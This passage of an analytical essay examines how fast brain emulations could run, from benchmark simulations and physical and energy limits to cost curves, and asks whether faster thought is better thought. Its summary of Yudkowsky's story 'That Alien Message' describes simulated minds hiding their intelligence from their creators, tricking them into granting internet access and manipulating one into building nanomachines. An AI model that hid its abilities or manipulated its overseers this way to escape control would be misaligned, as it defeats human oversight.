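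|---|---|---|
| About 7 per second | 65 s | 1/65 |
| About 15 per second | 78.8 s | 1/79 |
| About 30 per second | 118.8 s | 1/119 |

The speed of roughly 1/120 of real time therefore applies only to the busiest case. The researchers simulated four seconds of activity and took their timings from the last 0.8 seconds. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a second report on the project, gives the same three times and notes that they exclude reading and writing data.

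The model reached even this speed with large simplifications. A neuron in its cortex receives 1,000 connections on average, and one in its cerebellum only 100, while Lu and colleagues accept that the real number can be as high as 10,000. These averages imply about 24 trillion connections, half the reported total, probably because the fast and slow receptors at each connection are counted as two synapses.

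The Digital Brain also has no transmission delays and no learning. Its large-scale wiring comes from brain scans of one of the researchers, but the scans cannot show individual connections, so the model draws those at random. Lu and colleagues tuned the model until its simulated scan signals resembled the real ones, with an average correlation of 0.93 at rest. They did the initial tuning on a smaller version with 200 million neurons and about 100 connections per neuron. The match is evidence about the broad rhythm of activity across brain regions, but provides little evidence about whether the network could think.

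In a commentary on the work, *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) estimate that the model has about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the computing power of the largest supercomputers. They conclude that those machines are close to what a model with every synapse would need to run at all. Such a model may still run far slower than real time.

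The LessWrong memo's estimated top speed for a human emulation, 5× real time, is over 300 times that of the quickest Digital Brain run, even though the memo's model has more detailed neurons. The memo's newer chips have about five times the total memory bandwidth of the Digital Brain hardware, so most of the improvement would have to come from better software and networking.

CerebroSim, from September 2026, has the same number of neurons and about twice as many synapses, 100 trillion. Feng and colleagues report computing times of 2,867 to 2,930 seconds, or about 49 minutes, but not how much brain activity they simulated, so the paper doesn't establish CerebroSim's speed relative to a brain. If they simulated one minute of activity, it ran about 49 times slower than real time, and if they simulated ten seconds, nearly 300 times slower.

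The whole-brain model ran about 3.8 times faster with four times as many nodes. Unlike the small cortical network, a human-sized model has plenty of work for every node, so adding hardware can still make it faster. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought the biological evidence was too limited to model it across a whole brain.

### Analog chips

The BrainScaleS machines, developed at Heidelberg University, are much faster than any of these because the voltage in their neuron circuits changes as a real neuron's does, but far more quickly. The first version ran at 10,000× real time, and its successor, BrainScaleS-2, runs at about 1,000×.

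A BrainScaleS-2 chip has only 131,072 synapses, so Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the cortical test network would need over 2,000 chips. Spikes would then have to travel between chips, and at 1,000× the shortest delay in the network allows only 0.1 µs for the trip. So far, only a reduced version of the network has fitted on the older machine. BrainScaleS proves that electronic neurons can run at 1,000×, but nobody has shown that a densely connected brain can run that fast.

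### Size, detail and learning

Simulations slow down as networks grow, largely because the hardware has not grown in proportion. The record run of the cortical network had about 19,000 neurons on each chip, and the Digital Brain had about 6 million. Speed also depends on the number of connections and the level of detail. The fly brain has nearly twice as many neurons as the cortical network but a twentieth of the connections, which helps 12 small chips simulate it in real time or faster. The Digital Brain has about 9,000 times as many neurons as the mouse cortex simulation, which ran only two to four times faster because each of its neurons takes much more computing.

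An emulation of a person would have to include much of what these models omit, most importantly learning. Senk and colleagues expect learning to slow down even the square-millimetre network, and say that current simulators cannot handle it in larger models. Wang and Aimone think that learning and branching neurons could eventually make the neurons require more computation than the synapses. An emulation with fixed synapses might run faster, but it would gain little from a thousand subjective years because it could form no lasting memories.

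## Physical ceilings on speed and what speed costs

Electronic neurons already run at 1,000 times biological speed or more, though only in small networks. Hanson thinks a whole emulated brain could run about a million times faster than a biological one, with cost rising only in proportion to speed over nearly all of that range. He argues from the physics of signals and switches, so the fact that present simulations are slow doesn't refute him.

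### The case for a million-fold speedup

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book about a society of emulated people, or "ems", compares nerve fibres with wires in its chapter *Scales*. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. The signals on the circuit board are therefore about one million to 300 million times faster. If signal delay were the only limit, a machine the size of a brain could run faster than a brain by a factor in that range.

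The lower figure applies to a uniform speedup. If the whole machine ran 300 million times faster than the brain, signals replacing those in the slowest fibres would arrive on time, but signals replacing those in the fastest fibres would take 240 times as long as they should.

Hanson estimates that a computer could emulate a neuron about a million times faster than the neuron reacts. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 ms to react, and the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. The estimate assumes that a program could compute the neuron's firing in 10,000 of those switching times. Hanson considers this feasible because quite complex parallel programs can run in that many cycles.

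This estimate is optimistic about the hardware. Most simulators advance in steps of 0.1 ms, so 20 ms takes 200 steps, and 10,000 cycles allow only 50 for each. A processor's clock also runs far more slowly than its fastest transistor can switch, because a signal has to pass through many transistors in each cycle. Nvidia's H100 reaches at most 1.98 billion cycles per second, according to *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (Afzal, Li and Panzlaff, 2026). At that rate 10,000 cycles take 5 µs, which gives a speedup of about 4,000×. To reach a million, the chip would have to complete each step in a fifth of a clock cycle. This limit applies to machines that compute in steps and isn't a limit of physics, since analog circuits like those of BrainScaleS have no steps to complete.

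### The size of the machine

Hanson says his signal argument depends on the machine being as small as a brain. A smaller machine could run even faster. By the same reasoning, a larger one, such as a data centre running an emulation, must run slower.

Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, so a signal takes half a microsecond to cross a hall 100 metres wide. If the biological connection has a delay of 1 ms, the signal arrives on time only up to a speedup of 2,000×. At the circuit-board signal speed that Hanson uses, the limit is 1,500×.

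| Width of the machine | Time for a signal to cross | Highest speedup for a 1 ms connection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.5 nanoseconds | 2,000,000× |
| 1 m | 5 nanoseconds | 200,000× |
| 10 m | 50 nanoseconds | 20,000× |
| 100 m | 0.5 µs | 2,000× |
| 1 km | 5 µs | 200× |

Some fibres run most of the length of the brain, so their replacements must run most of the length of the hall. If the hall kept the brain's layout but enlarged it about 600 times, every wire would be 600 times longer, and Hanson's lower figure of 1.25 million× would again fall to about 2,000×. Switches and processors add their own delays, which in present supercomputers are often longer than the signals' travel time.

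Building a smaller machine would help, but the same heat would have to escape from less space. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A brain-sized machine of about 1.3 litres that used the same energy per thought would give off 20 megawatts at a million times human speed. Hanson expects em cities to pump in icy slurry and pump out nearly boiling water, through pipes that fill about half the city. Warming a litre of water from freezing to boiling absorbs about 0.42 megajoules, so the machine would need almost 50 litres per second at a million times human speed, and about a twentieth of a litre per second at 1,000 times.

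Current hardware uses far more energy than a brain. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 20,000 chips in the 2026 LessWrong memo would draw up to 14 megawatts. Even if they reached the memo's 5× speed, each subjective second would take up to 2.8 million joules, compared with 20 joules for the brain.

A simple model combines the two limits. Let *p* be the energy that one subjective second takes and *s* the speedup, so that the machine gives off *p × s* watts. If cooling can remove *q* watts from each cubic metre, a cube-shaped machine must be at least *(ps/q)^(1/3)* metres wide. Signals that travel at speed *v* must cross that width within the biological delay *d*, sped up by *s*. Together these conditions give

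*s ≤ (vd)^(3/4) × (q/p)^(1/4)*

With the memo's chips, a delay of 1 ms, glass fibre and an assumed 10 kilowatts of cooling per cubic metre, the maximum speedup is about 2,300×, in a cube 87 metres wide that draws 6.5 gigawatts. Hardware as efficient as the brain could reach about 45,000× in a cube 4.5 metres wide. This 140,000-fold gain in efficiency makes the emulation only 19 times faster, because the maximum speed rises with the fourth root of efficiency. Better cooling has the same weak effect, so a million-fold speedup needs enormous progress in both. The model includes only the delay due to distance, so real machines would be slower.

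### Why faster switching takes more energy

An ordinary chip represents bits as electric charge and turns the energy of that charge into heat when it switches. The energy per switch is proportional to the square of the voltage *V*, so power follows the rule

*power ∝ C × V² × f*

where *C* is the electrical capacitance of the circuit and *f* the clock frequency. Transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster. If voltage rose in step with frequency, a doubled clock would take four times the energy per operation and eight times the power.

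Real chips follow this rule only loosely. Afzal and colleagues found that the power drawn by four models of Nvidia chip running molecular simulations rose linearly with clock frequency up to a certain point, then much more steeply. Very slow clocks also waste energy, because a chip draws some power whenever it is on and a slow one stays on longer. *GreenLLM* (2025) found that processing a language model's prompts took the least energy at about 1 GHz on a chip with a top speed of 1.41 GHz. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) found that when a newer chip hits its power limit, its voltage falls much less than its clock speed, so slowing down saves less than the rule predicts.

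Even without these engineering losses, a computer that erases information must give off some heat, as the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of a computer that adds two numbers and keeps only the answer, 4, losing the information about whether it added 2 and 2 or 1 and 3. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards* calculates that a trillion transistors, each switching a trillion times a second, would lose about 3 kilowatts this way.

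The minimum power for an emulation running in real time is small. If it needs 10¹⁸ operations per second and each one erases 100 bits, Landauer's limit is 0.3 watts. The limit rises to 300 watts at 1,000× and 300 kilowatts at 1,000,000×. At that speed, a space the size of a skull would have to give off as much heat as 400 H100s.

But a computer can reach Landauer's limit only by working infinitely slowly. Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing*, add a term for speed. An operation that takes time *τ* costs at least

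*W = kT ln 2 + a/τ*

The constant *a* depends on the technology. Measurements of an Intel processor give an estimate of about 10⁻²⁰ joule-seconds for present electronics. At a billion operations per second, that makes the second term billions of times larger than the first. Quantum mechanics might allow a value 13 orders of magnitude lower, though nobody has proposed a system that would achieve it.

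Under this formula, the power a machine needs depends on how it gets faster. If the same processors run ten times faster, each operation must take a tenth of the time. The second term grows tenfold, and since there are also ten times as many operations per second, that part of the power grows a hundredfold. With ten times as many processors at the original speed, the energy per operation stays the same and the power grows only tenfold. Konopik and colleagues conclude that an ideal parallel computer can stay close to Landauer's limit however large the problem, while a serial one cannot. A brain emulation can speed up by adding processors until its neurons can't be divided among any more of them, after which it needs faster processors.

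Quantum mechanics limits how many operations per second a given amount of energy allows. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) shows that this total stays the same however the designer divides the energy among logic gates. Fewer gates can each run faster, so compact machines suit serial work and spread-out machines suit parallel work.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can avoid most erasing. Charles Bennett argued in 1973 that a machine could run a calculation, copy the answer, then run the calculation backwards to clear its memory. The circuits must also return the energy of each signal to the power supply instead of turning it into heat. Frank says in *Introduction to Reversible Computing* that the recovered share could in theory come arbitrarily close to 100% as hardware improves. About a dozen research programmes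 have made test chips of this kind, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026).

The energy savings of reversible computing depend on running slowly. Earley (2022) proved in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* that any reversible computer in thermal contact with its surroundings gives off heat, and that the minimum heat per operation is proportional to the computer's speed. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for reversible circuits, describes the tradeoff between speed and energy as "roughly one for one". At half speed, each operation gives off half the heat and the processor uses a quarter of the power. Four processors at half speed therefore do twice the work of one at full speed, using the same total power.

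Reversible processors are better suited to running many emulations than to running a single fast one. Heat has to leave through a machine's surface, which grows more slowly than its volume. In Earley's calculation, a sphere of reversible processors ten times wider does about 316 times as much work per second, compared with 100 times for ordinary processors. But each reversible processor in the larger sphere runs at less than a third of the speed of one in the smaller sphere.

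Low energy slows communication between processors even more than it slows their separate work. In *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley (2020) considers processors with so little energy that they move randomly back and forth between steps, with only a slight bias forwards. If the bias is 1%, a processor working alone makes about one step of progress in a hundred moves. Two processors that must meet before either can continue succeed only about once in ten thousand moves, because the first to arrive usually moves away before the other gets there. Earley proposes letting only a few processors communicate at a time and giving them a larger share of the energy. This is a poor fit for a brain, because its parts exchange signals all the time.

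Clearing memory by running steps backwards also takes extra steps. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, worked out the schedule that uses the least energy on a machine that can store only a few intermediate states. The schedule repeats a reversible block of steps and erases one state after each block. In one example, the machine has room for four states, and an erasure uses eight times as much energy as a reversible move. If each move uses one unit of energy, four steps of progress take nine moves and one erasure, using 17 units. Erasing after every step would use 36 units but need only four moves. The reversible schedule therefore saves more than half the energy but takes more than twice as many moves.

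### Hanson's cost curve

Hanson expects ems on reversible hardware to use much less energy than human brains do at the same speed, and to spend about as much on renting the hardware as on energy and cooling. The even split follows because each operation uses more energy when it runs faster. If an operation takes time *τ*, renting the processor for that time costs *hτ* and the energy costs *e/τ*. The total is lowest when the two are equal. Doubling the speed from that point halves the rent and doubles the energy cost per operation, which raises the total by 25%. At ten times the lowest-cost speed, an operation costs about five times as much.

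A buyer who wants a faster em would avoid that premium by renting more processors and running each at its cheapest speed. Twice as many processors cost twice as much and run the em twice as fast. Hanson thinks this holds from at most a millionth of human speed to at least a million times human speed. He calls the upper end the "top cheap" speed, beyond which each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost. *Scales* notes that this speed could be lower if energy and cooling are the tighter limits.

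When cost is proportional to speed, an hour of subjective thought costs the same at any speed. An em that costs $1 an hour at human speed costs $1,000 an hour at 1,000×, but it gets through a thousand subjective hours in that time. Below the top cheap speed, the buyer therefore gets the same thinking sooner at no extra charge.

The curve also has a floor. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains it with two ems. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing, but both need the same amount of memory to store their brains. The cost per outside hour is

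*cost = M + C × s*

where *M* is the cost of memory, *C* the cost of computing at human speed and *s* the speedup. Slowing down saves money until the two parts are about equal, at *s = M/C*. From there, halving the speed saves only a quarter of the cost, and each further halving saves less.

Hanson used Grace's estimates of the brain's memory and computing needs to place this floor between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle value of 10⁻¹⁰. An em running at the middle value since the beginning of the universe would have lived a little over a year, compared with about an hour at the lowest speed and about 14,000 years at the highest. Hanson says in his blog post *The Ghosts Of Em* that the ratio between memory and computing costs has changed little in four decades, which gives some reason to project it forwards.

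These figures depend on a slow em being able to sit in cheap storage and take short turns on shared processors. On the LessWrong memo's machine, the brain stays in the chips' fast memory, so running slower would save almost nothing. Moving it to disks between turns would make slower speeds cheaper, down to a floor where storage costs as much as computing. If two petabytes of disk cost $40,000 and last five years, storage costs about 90 cents an hour, against $8,000 for a subjective hour of computing. That puts the floor at about a ten-thousandth of human speed, a hundred times above the top of Hanson's range. A more detailed brain model that needed more computing for the same memory would lower the floor.

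### Where proportional cost breaks down

A large speedup has to come from using more chips, because the H100's fastest clock setting is less than six times its slowest. Each of those chips can stay at an efficient setting. This answers critics of the proportional curve, who argue that a 1,000× emulation should cost much more than 1,000 times as much because chips lose efficiency at higher clock speeds. Energy is also a small part of the cost today. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the memo's 20,000 chips would use about $1,100 of electricity an hour, or 3% of their rent. At these prices, running chips somewhat faster than their most energy-efficient speed saves money.

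Communication between processors is a more serious difficulty. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* notes that as a computer gets larger, the number of connections needed for its processors to exchange data quickly grows faster than the number of processors. The brain's layout reduces this problem because many of its connections are short. If the brain were divided into cubes, each with its own processor and exchanging signals only with its neighbours, halving the cubes' width would give eight times as many processors. Each would handle an eighth of the tissue but a quarter of the surface, so traffic per unit of computing would double. With a million times as many processors, it would be a hundred times as high, and the brain's long fibres would add to that.

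Many slow processors can therefore run one fast mind, but only until they spend most of their time waiting for each other. With LineShine's links, expanding the memo's machine from 200,000 chips to two million would cost ten times as much but raise its maximum speed only from about 45× to about 85× human speed. The highest speed such a machine can reach cheaply is a few tens of times human speed.

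Faster links would move that point, but at a million times human speed, a 0.1 ms step lasts a tenth of a nanosecond, in which light in a glass fibre travels 2 centimetres. Hanson's top cheap speed therefore requires a machine about as compact as a brain, with neighbouring neurons no more than a couple of centimetres apart and almost no delay beyond signal travel time.

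## Whether thinking faster is thinking better

A faster emulation delivers the same thinking sooner, but people disagree about whether it also delivers better thinking. Bostrom counts a fast enough human mind as superintelligent, while the philosopher David Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. The disagreement is partly about what "intelligence" means, but it is also about how far a human brain could get with centuries to think.

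### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three kinds of mind that could greatly outperform people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, draws a similar distinction for a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

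Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a brain emulation on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his estimate that at 10,000×, the emulation could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At 1,000,000×, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic is right, since four hours at 10,000× is about four and a half subjective years, and a thousand years at 1,000,000× takes 8.8 hours. But the thesis would be the same one the emulated person could have written in four and a half years at ordinary speed, and its subject could not require a laboratory or replies from a supervisor.

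Bostrom uses animals to explain what he means by quality. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, and people have trained chimpanzees intensively, yet none of these animals has a complex language. Bostrom attributes the difference to how the human brain is built. He also mentions people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise or hum a simple tune although their minds are otherwise normal. Running such a person's brain a thousand times faster would not help, because it would still lack the ability to recognise the tune.

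### Vinge's dog

Vinge had made a similar distinction in 1993 when he asked, rhetorically, whether a thousand years of "doggy living" at very high speed would add up to any human insight. He added that a dog's mind might do something different if it were "cleverly rewired" before being run fast. Speed would then only hasten an insight that the rewiring had made possible.

Nobody can test what one dog would achieve in a thousand years. The hundreds of millions of dogs alive today together live hundreds of millions of years every calendar year without discovering arithmetic, but those years are split among short, separate lives, so they don't show what one long life would produce. A better reason to expect little is that a dog has no language to state a result in and no way to write it down, so its later years could not build much on its earlier ones.

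People a thousand years ago had brains of much the same design as people have today, and people have since developed calculus, genetics and computers. This is good evidence that a human brain could achieve more than it does in one lifetime. It is weaker evidence about what one mind could do alone, since billions of people shared the work and many of them ran experiments.

Some ideas may still be as far beyond the human brain as calculus is beyond a dog's. Bostrom speculates that philosophy has made slow progress because the human cortex is badly suited to it. If that's true, a philosopher running at 1,000× would mostly produce more philosophy of the present standard. But a fast human, unlike a dog, could also study brains and try to design a better one. Bostrom calls this "indirect reach", and thinks that any of his three kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. The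 result would be a different mind, though, and an emulation whose design stays the same has only its direct reach, which is what a human brain can do with more time.

### Two kinds of explosion

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. In an intelligence explosion, machines smarter than people design even smarter machines, and the process repeats. In a speed explosion, machines of human intelligence design faster processors, move onto them and finish the next design sooner.

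Suppose that each new design takes two subjective years and doubles the speed. The first takes two calendar years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. However many designs follow, the total never exceeds four years. After ten designs the machines run 1,024 times faster than at the start but are no smarter. Chalmers also describes a version in which speed and intelligence both increase, with each generation 10% more intelligent than the last. The tenth would be about 2.6 times as intelligent as the first designers, if intelligence can be measured on a scale where such ratios are meaningful.

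Chalmers acknowledges that physical limits would stop either series at some point. He calls the two explosions logically independent, since either could happen without the other. He assumes that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence to keep the argument tidy, and he does not defend this assumption at length.

### The case that speed adds no ability

A deflationary argument would turn Chalmers's assumption into a conclusion:

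1. A uniform speedup changes only how much wall-clock time the brain's activity takes.
2. So the original brain could think anything that the fast emulation thinks, if it had longer.
3. So speed gives a mind no ability that it did not already have.

The first step is true by definition. The second needs two small qualifications. First, because brains are noisy, the slow original would have the same range of possible thoughts rather than the identical ones. Second, it would need the same inputs at the same points in its thinking, but a fast emulation that exchanges messages with ordinary people receives far fewer per subjective year than they do.

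A bigger problem is that the second step depends on the condition "if it had longer", and a living brain does not have more time. The third step assumes that a person's abilities include anything they could do in unlimited time.

Whether someone has an ability must depend partly on how long they would take to use it. Bostrom points out that an average person with unlimited paper and time could carry out any computation by hand. This would include every step in the workings of a quality superintelligence, if a computer can run one. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a human brain as a network of simplified neurons takes 10¹⁸ operations for each second of brain activity. At one operation per second, a person would need about 32 billion years to work through that single second. If being able to finish eventually were enough, no computer program could have an ability that people lack,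 and hardly anyone uses the word "ability" that way.

### A thousand working years

A thousand working years is twenty-five careers of forty years each. Twenty-five researchers could work those years in succession, but each would have to learn the subject from the beginning, and anything they hadn't written down, such as a half-formed hunch or a sense of which approaches were hopeless, would be lost when they died. A single emulation would learn the subject once and keep whatever hunches it didn't forget.

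*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, considers what people could do in a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* where a year passes for every day outside, a speedup of 365×. Branwen finds surprisingly few uses for it. A student could go in for a few weeks and come out with a dozen PhDs, but would have spent the best years of life in something like a prison cell. An emulation does not age as a body does, so it would give up much less to earn the same degrees. At five years each, they would take sixty subjective years, or 22 days at 1,000×.

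Branwen suspects that people who see little value in speed are picturing the sealed room, where a researcher whose laptop breaks has to wait up to a year for a replacement. An emulation could stay in contact with the world, even if replies came slowly, and could switch to another task or slow itself down while it waited.

The room also separates speed from long life. The student thinks faster but still dies after the same number of subjective years, so the room adds nothing to the total thinking in a lifetime. An emulation running at ordinary speed can go on for centuries, but it takes sixty calendar years to earn the degrees. The fast emulation's extra centuries come from not ageing, and its speed lets it finish them while somebody still wants the results. So the deflationary argument is correct if we compare the fast emulation with a slow one that never ages, but not if we compare it with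 a living person.

Those centuries would be worth more because learning changes what a mind can grasp, even when the brain's design stays the same. Bostrom gives the usual estimate that people can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at once, but what fits into one chunk depends on experience. Most people can't hold twelve unrelated letters in mind, but they can easily hold three familiar four-letter words.

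Notation has a similar effect. In the ninth century, the mathematician al-Khwarizmi stated a problem in words: a square and ten of its roots together make 39. A modern student writes *x² + 10x = 39*, sees the whole problem at a glance and solves it by routine. Mathematicians took centuries to develop that notation, but a teenager can learn to use it in weeks. An emulation running at 1,000× would have a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. It could invent such tools, spend hundreds of subjective years thinking with them, and perhaps do better work per subjective hour than it did at the start.

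This is the best reason to believe that thinking faster can become thinking better, but the evidence for it comes from ordinary lifetimes and the history of whole societies. Nobody knows whether one person's mind would keep improving, or even stay healthy, for a thousand years.

Speed also doesn't improve what an emulation can work out in a single moment of thought. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so Bostrom reckons that anything the brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential steps. At 1,000×, the emulation goes through the same steps in under a millisecond. If a person can't see the answer at a glance, neither can the emulation, but it can look about a thousand times while a person looks once.

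### Beating a deadline

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) argues that some abilities consist in being quick enough. The essay is part of his dispute with the philosopher John Searle over whether running the right program could give a machine a mind. Dennett thinks it could, but only if the machine runs the program fast enough to deal with the world.

Dennett imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower because it is made of beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world, so Dennett would call only that one a mind. All that matters for him is a machine's speed relative to its surroundings, and he does not think that some special property appears above a critical speed. If everything important in the universe happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down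 by the same factor without losing anything.

Dennett worried that computers would be too slow. He gives the example of missile-defence software that is correct in every detail but runs a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile. His reasoning applies equally to faster thinking. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so a person emulated at 1,000× speed would have three subjective weeks to work out whether a warning was genuine. If the analysis takes a week of thought, the emulation can finish in time, while the original would reach the same conclusion too late.

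This kind of ability depends on how fast everyone else is thinking. If the attacker's planners also run at 1,000×, the defender gains no time relative to them for responding to each new move. The defender still keeps some of the advantage, because the missile takes half an hour to arrive either way.

Dennett and Chalmers disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a person takes a one-hour test of 40 questions, answers 30 correctly, doesn't get to 6 that they could have solved, and gets 4 wrong because they lack a necessary idea. At 1,000×, with the same hour on the examiner's clock, the person would score 36. Dennett's argument concerns the six questions the person ran out of time for, while Chalmers's assumption concerns the four that needed a missing idea. The person would also have most of a thousand subjective hours left over, and might use them to work out one or two of the missing ideas.

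### Where a thousand times more thought goes a short way

On some problems, each further step multiplies the number of possibilities. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves to choose from in a typical position. Looking *d* moves ahead, with each player's turn counted as one move, means examining about 35 to the power *d* positions. A player who can examine *s* times as many positions therefore sees further by

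*extra moves = log s ÷ log 35*

A thousandfold speedup (*s* = 1,000) lets the player look ahead 1.9 more moves, counting both sides, which is about one more move of their own and one more reply.

The result depends heavily on how many moves the player has to consider. Chess programs can use alpha-beta pruning to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice, which at best cuts the effective number of moves from 35 to about 6. Strong human players ignore most legal moves.

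| Moves considered in each position | Extra moves ahead at 1,000× | Extra moves ahead at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 12.6 |

A player with good judgement gains more depth from the same speedup than one who has to try every move. Guid and Bratko used three chess programs to study the returns from deeper search in more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the pattern of diminishing returns depends partly on the quality of the program's evaluation function, the rule it uses to judge a position without looking further ahead.

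Even two extra moves can help a lot in a contest. In a forum post quoted by chrisw (2026), Uri Blass recalls that doubling a chess program's speed used to add about 70 points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. A player with a 70-point lead can expect to score about 60%. A thousandfold speedup is ten doublings, so if each one had kept adding 70 points, the faster program would have scored about 98% against its slower copy. But extra speed helps little once both sides play nearly perfectly. Blass says that today's top programs gain almost nothing from doubled speed, and guesses that they would gain more if draws were not allowed.

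Better design can replace a lot of speed. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that a much later program, Stockfish 8, could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer. By its estimate, two decades of better software improved play about as much as running an old program 100 to 1,000 times faster would. Speed can make up for worse software in chess because the rules define every move, so a program that searches enough will find good ones. Speeding up a dog's brain would not help it prove theorems in the same way, because the dog has no list of possible theorems to search.

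### Where gains accumulate

Speed helps much more when a thinker can check partial progress and build on it. A lock with twelve dials of ten digits each has a trillion combinations. A thief who tries them a thousand times faster can open a lock with only three more dials in the same time. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the twelve dials take at most 120 attempts, and the faster thief can open a lock with a thousand times as many dials.

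A lot of intellectual work can be checked one part at a time, like a combination lock that clicks when each dial is set correctly. A programmer can test one part of a program before writing the next, and a mathematician who has proved a lemma can rely on it from then on. Progress can even speed up. In Bostrom's example of a jigsaw puzzle, the corners and edges are easy to find and the next pieces take longer, but the last ones go in quickly because few gaps remain.

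In other work, extra effort soon brings little improvement. Branwen notes that many optimisation problems, such as planning routes or schedules, already have fast methods that find good answers, so vastly more computing improves the result only slightly.

Scientific research is harder to place. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reports that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, based on an analysis the reader had not put online. The reader blames the way science is organised, because scientists cannot keep up with most of what others publish. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thinks the easy discoveries have already been made. The first graphene experiments needed little more than a flake of the material and a few wires, while later ones needed nearly flawless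 stacks of different materials.

The two explanations have opposite implications for a fast mind. If the trouble is organisation, a single researcher with a thousand subjective years would avoid most of it, because they would only have to keep track of their own results. If the problems themselves have become harder, the researcher would face the same decline as everyone else and would reach the harder problems sooner. The commenters had no evidence to decide between the two explanations, and both may be right.

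### *That Alien Message*

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* vividly depicts speed making a decisive difference. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The flickering transmits roughly four million bits of data over about seven weeks, then stops for ten years.

Scientists work out that the data form a kind of picture. After years of argument, they have two leading theories. The picture may show objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may be a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. The second picture fits the five-dimensional theory, and the third requires a major correction to its physics. By the fifth, they can predict almost exactly what will arrive.

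Humanity eventually concludes that it lives in a simulation, and that the beings who run it are slow and not very bright. People study these beings' psychology, trick them into granting internet access, and persuade one of them to mix the contents of some vials, which assemble into tiny machines. This takes three of the beings' days and half a billion human years, a speedup of about 60 billion. An emulation would experience three days as about eight years at 1,000× human speed and about 8,200 years at a million times, the fastest speed that Hanson expects to be cheap.

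The moral of Yudkowsky's story is that people waste most of the information their senses give them. On average, one new bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. A few pictures can still reveal an enormous amount to someone who thinks about them for long enough. He claims that a superintelligence watching a video of an apple falling would be considering general relativity by the third frame. The story's scientists have ten years to think about each frame because they think so fast.

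But they have many advantages besides speed. The average IQ in the story is 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, so these people would outthink the real world's population even without the speedup. Almost all of them work on the message. If there are eight billion of them, they can spend 80 billion person-years on each picture, while a lone Einstein at the same speed would have ten. They also test their theories on each other. Teachers show bright students only the first 32 rows of a picture to see whether the students' theories predict the other 224, which one person who had already seen the whole picture couldn't do alone.

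The later part of the plot relies on coordination, since humanity hides its intelligence from the senders for ages and nobody gives it away. Most people lie frozen while a crew of nine geniuses, clones known to work well together, runs the Earth. This crew resembles a small team of fast emulations more than a planet of scientists does. But another hundred million people are born into it over the course of the plan. If the crew always has nine members and the plan takes half a billion years, each serves for about 45 years. Nobody in the story thinks for longer than an ordinary career, so it doesn't show what one mind could do with thousands of years of continuous memory.

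Thought alone doesn't settle the main scientific question either. After ten years of work, the best minds on Earth still can't rule out either theory of the first picture. They can choose between the two only when the stars begin to flicker again.

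## What extra thinking time does for people

The closest evidence on whether longer thought improves one person's work comes from experiments and competitions in which people had minutes or hours more than usual. It is relevant because a person who gets ten hours for a one-hour task is in much the same position as an emulation of that person running at 10× for one hour.

People who react quickly and take in simple information quickly tend to score higher on intelligence tests. This is not evidence about what speeding up an emulation would do, because their brains differ from other people's in a way that a uniform speedup would not reproduce.

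### Quick thinkers and fast emulations

In *The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition*, Salthouse (1996) tried to explain why scores on memory and reasoning tests fall with age. He proposed that many mental operations slow as adults get older, and that this slowing harms thinking through two mechanisms.

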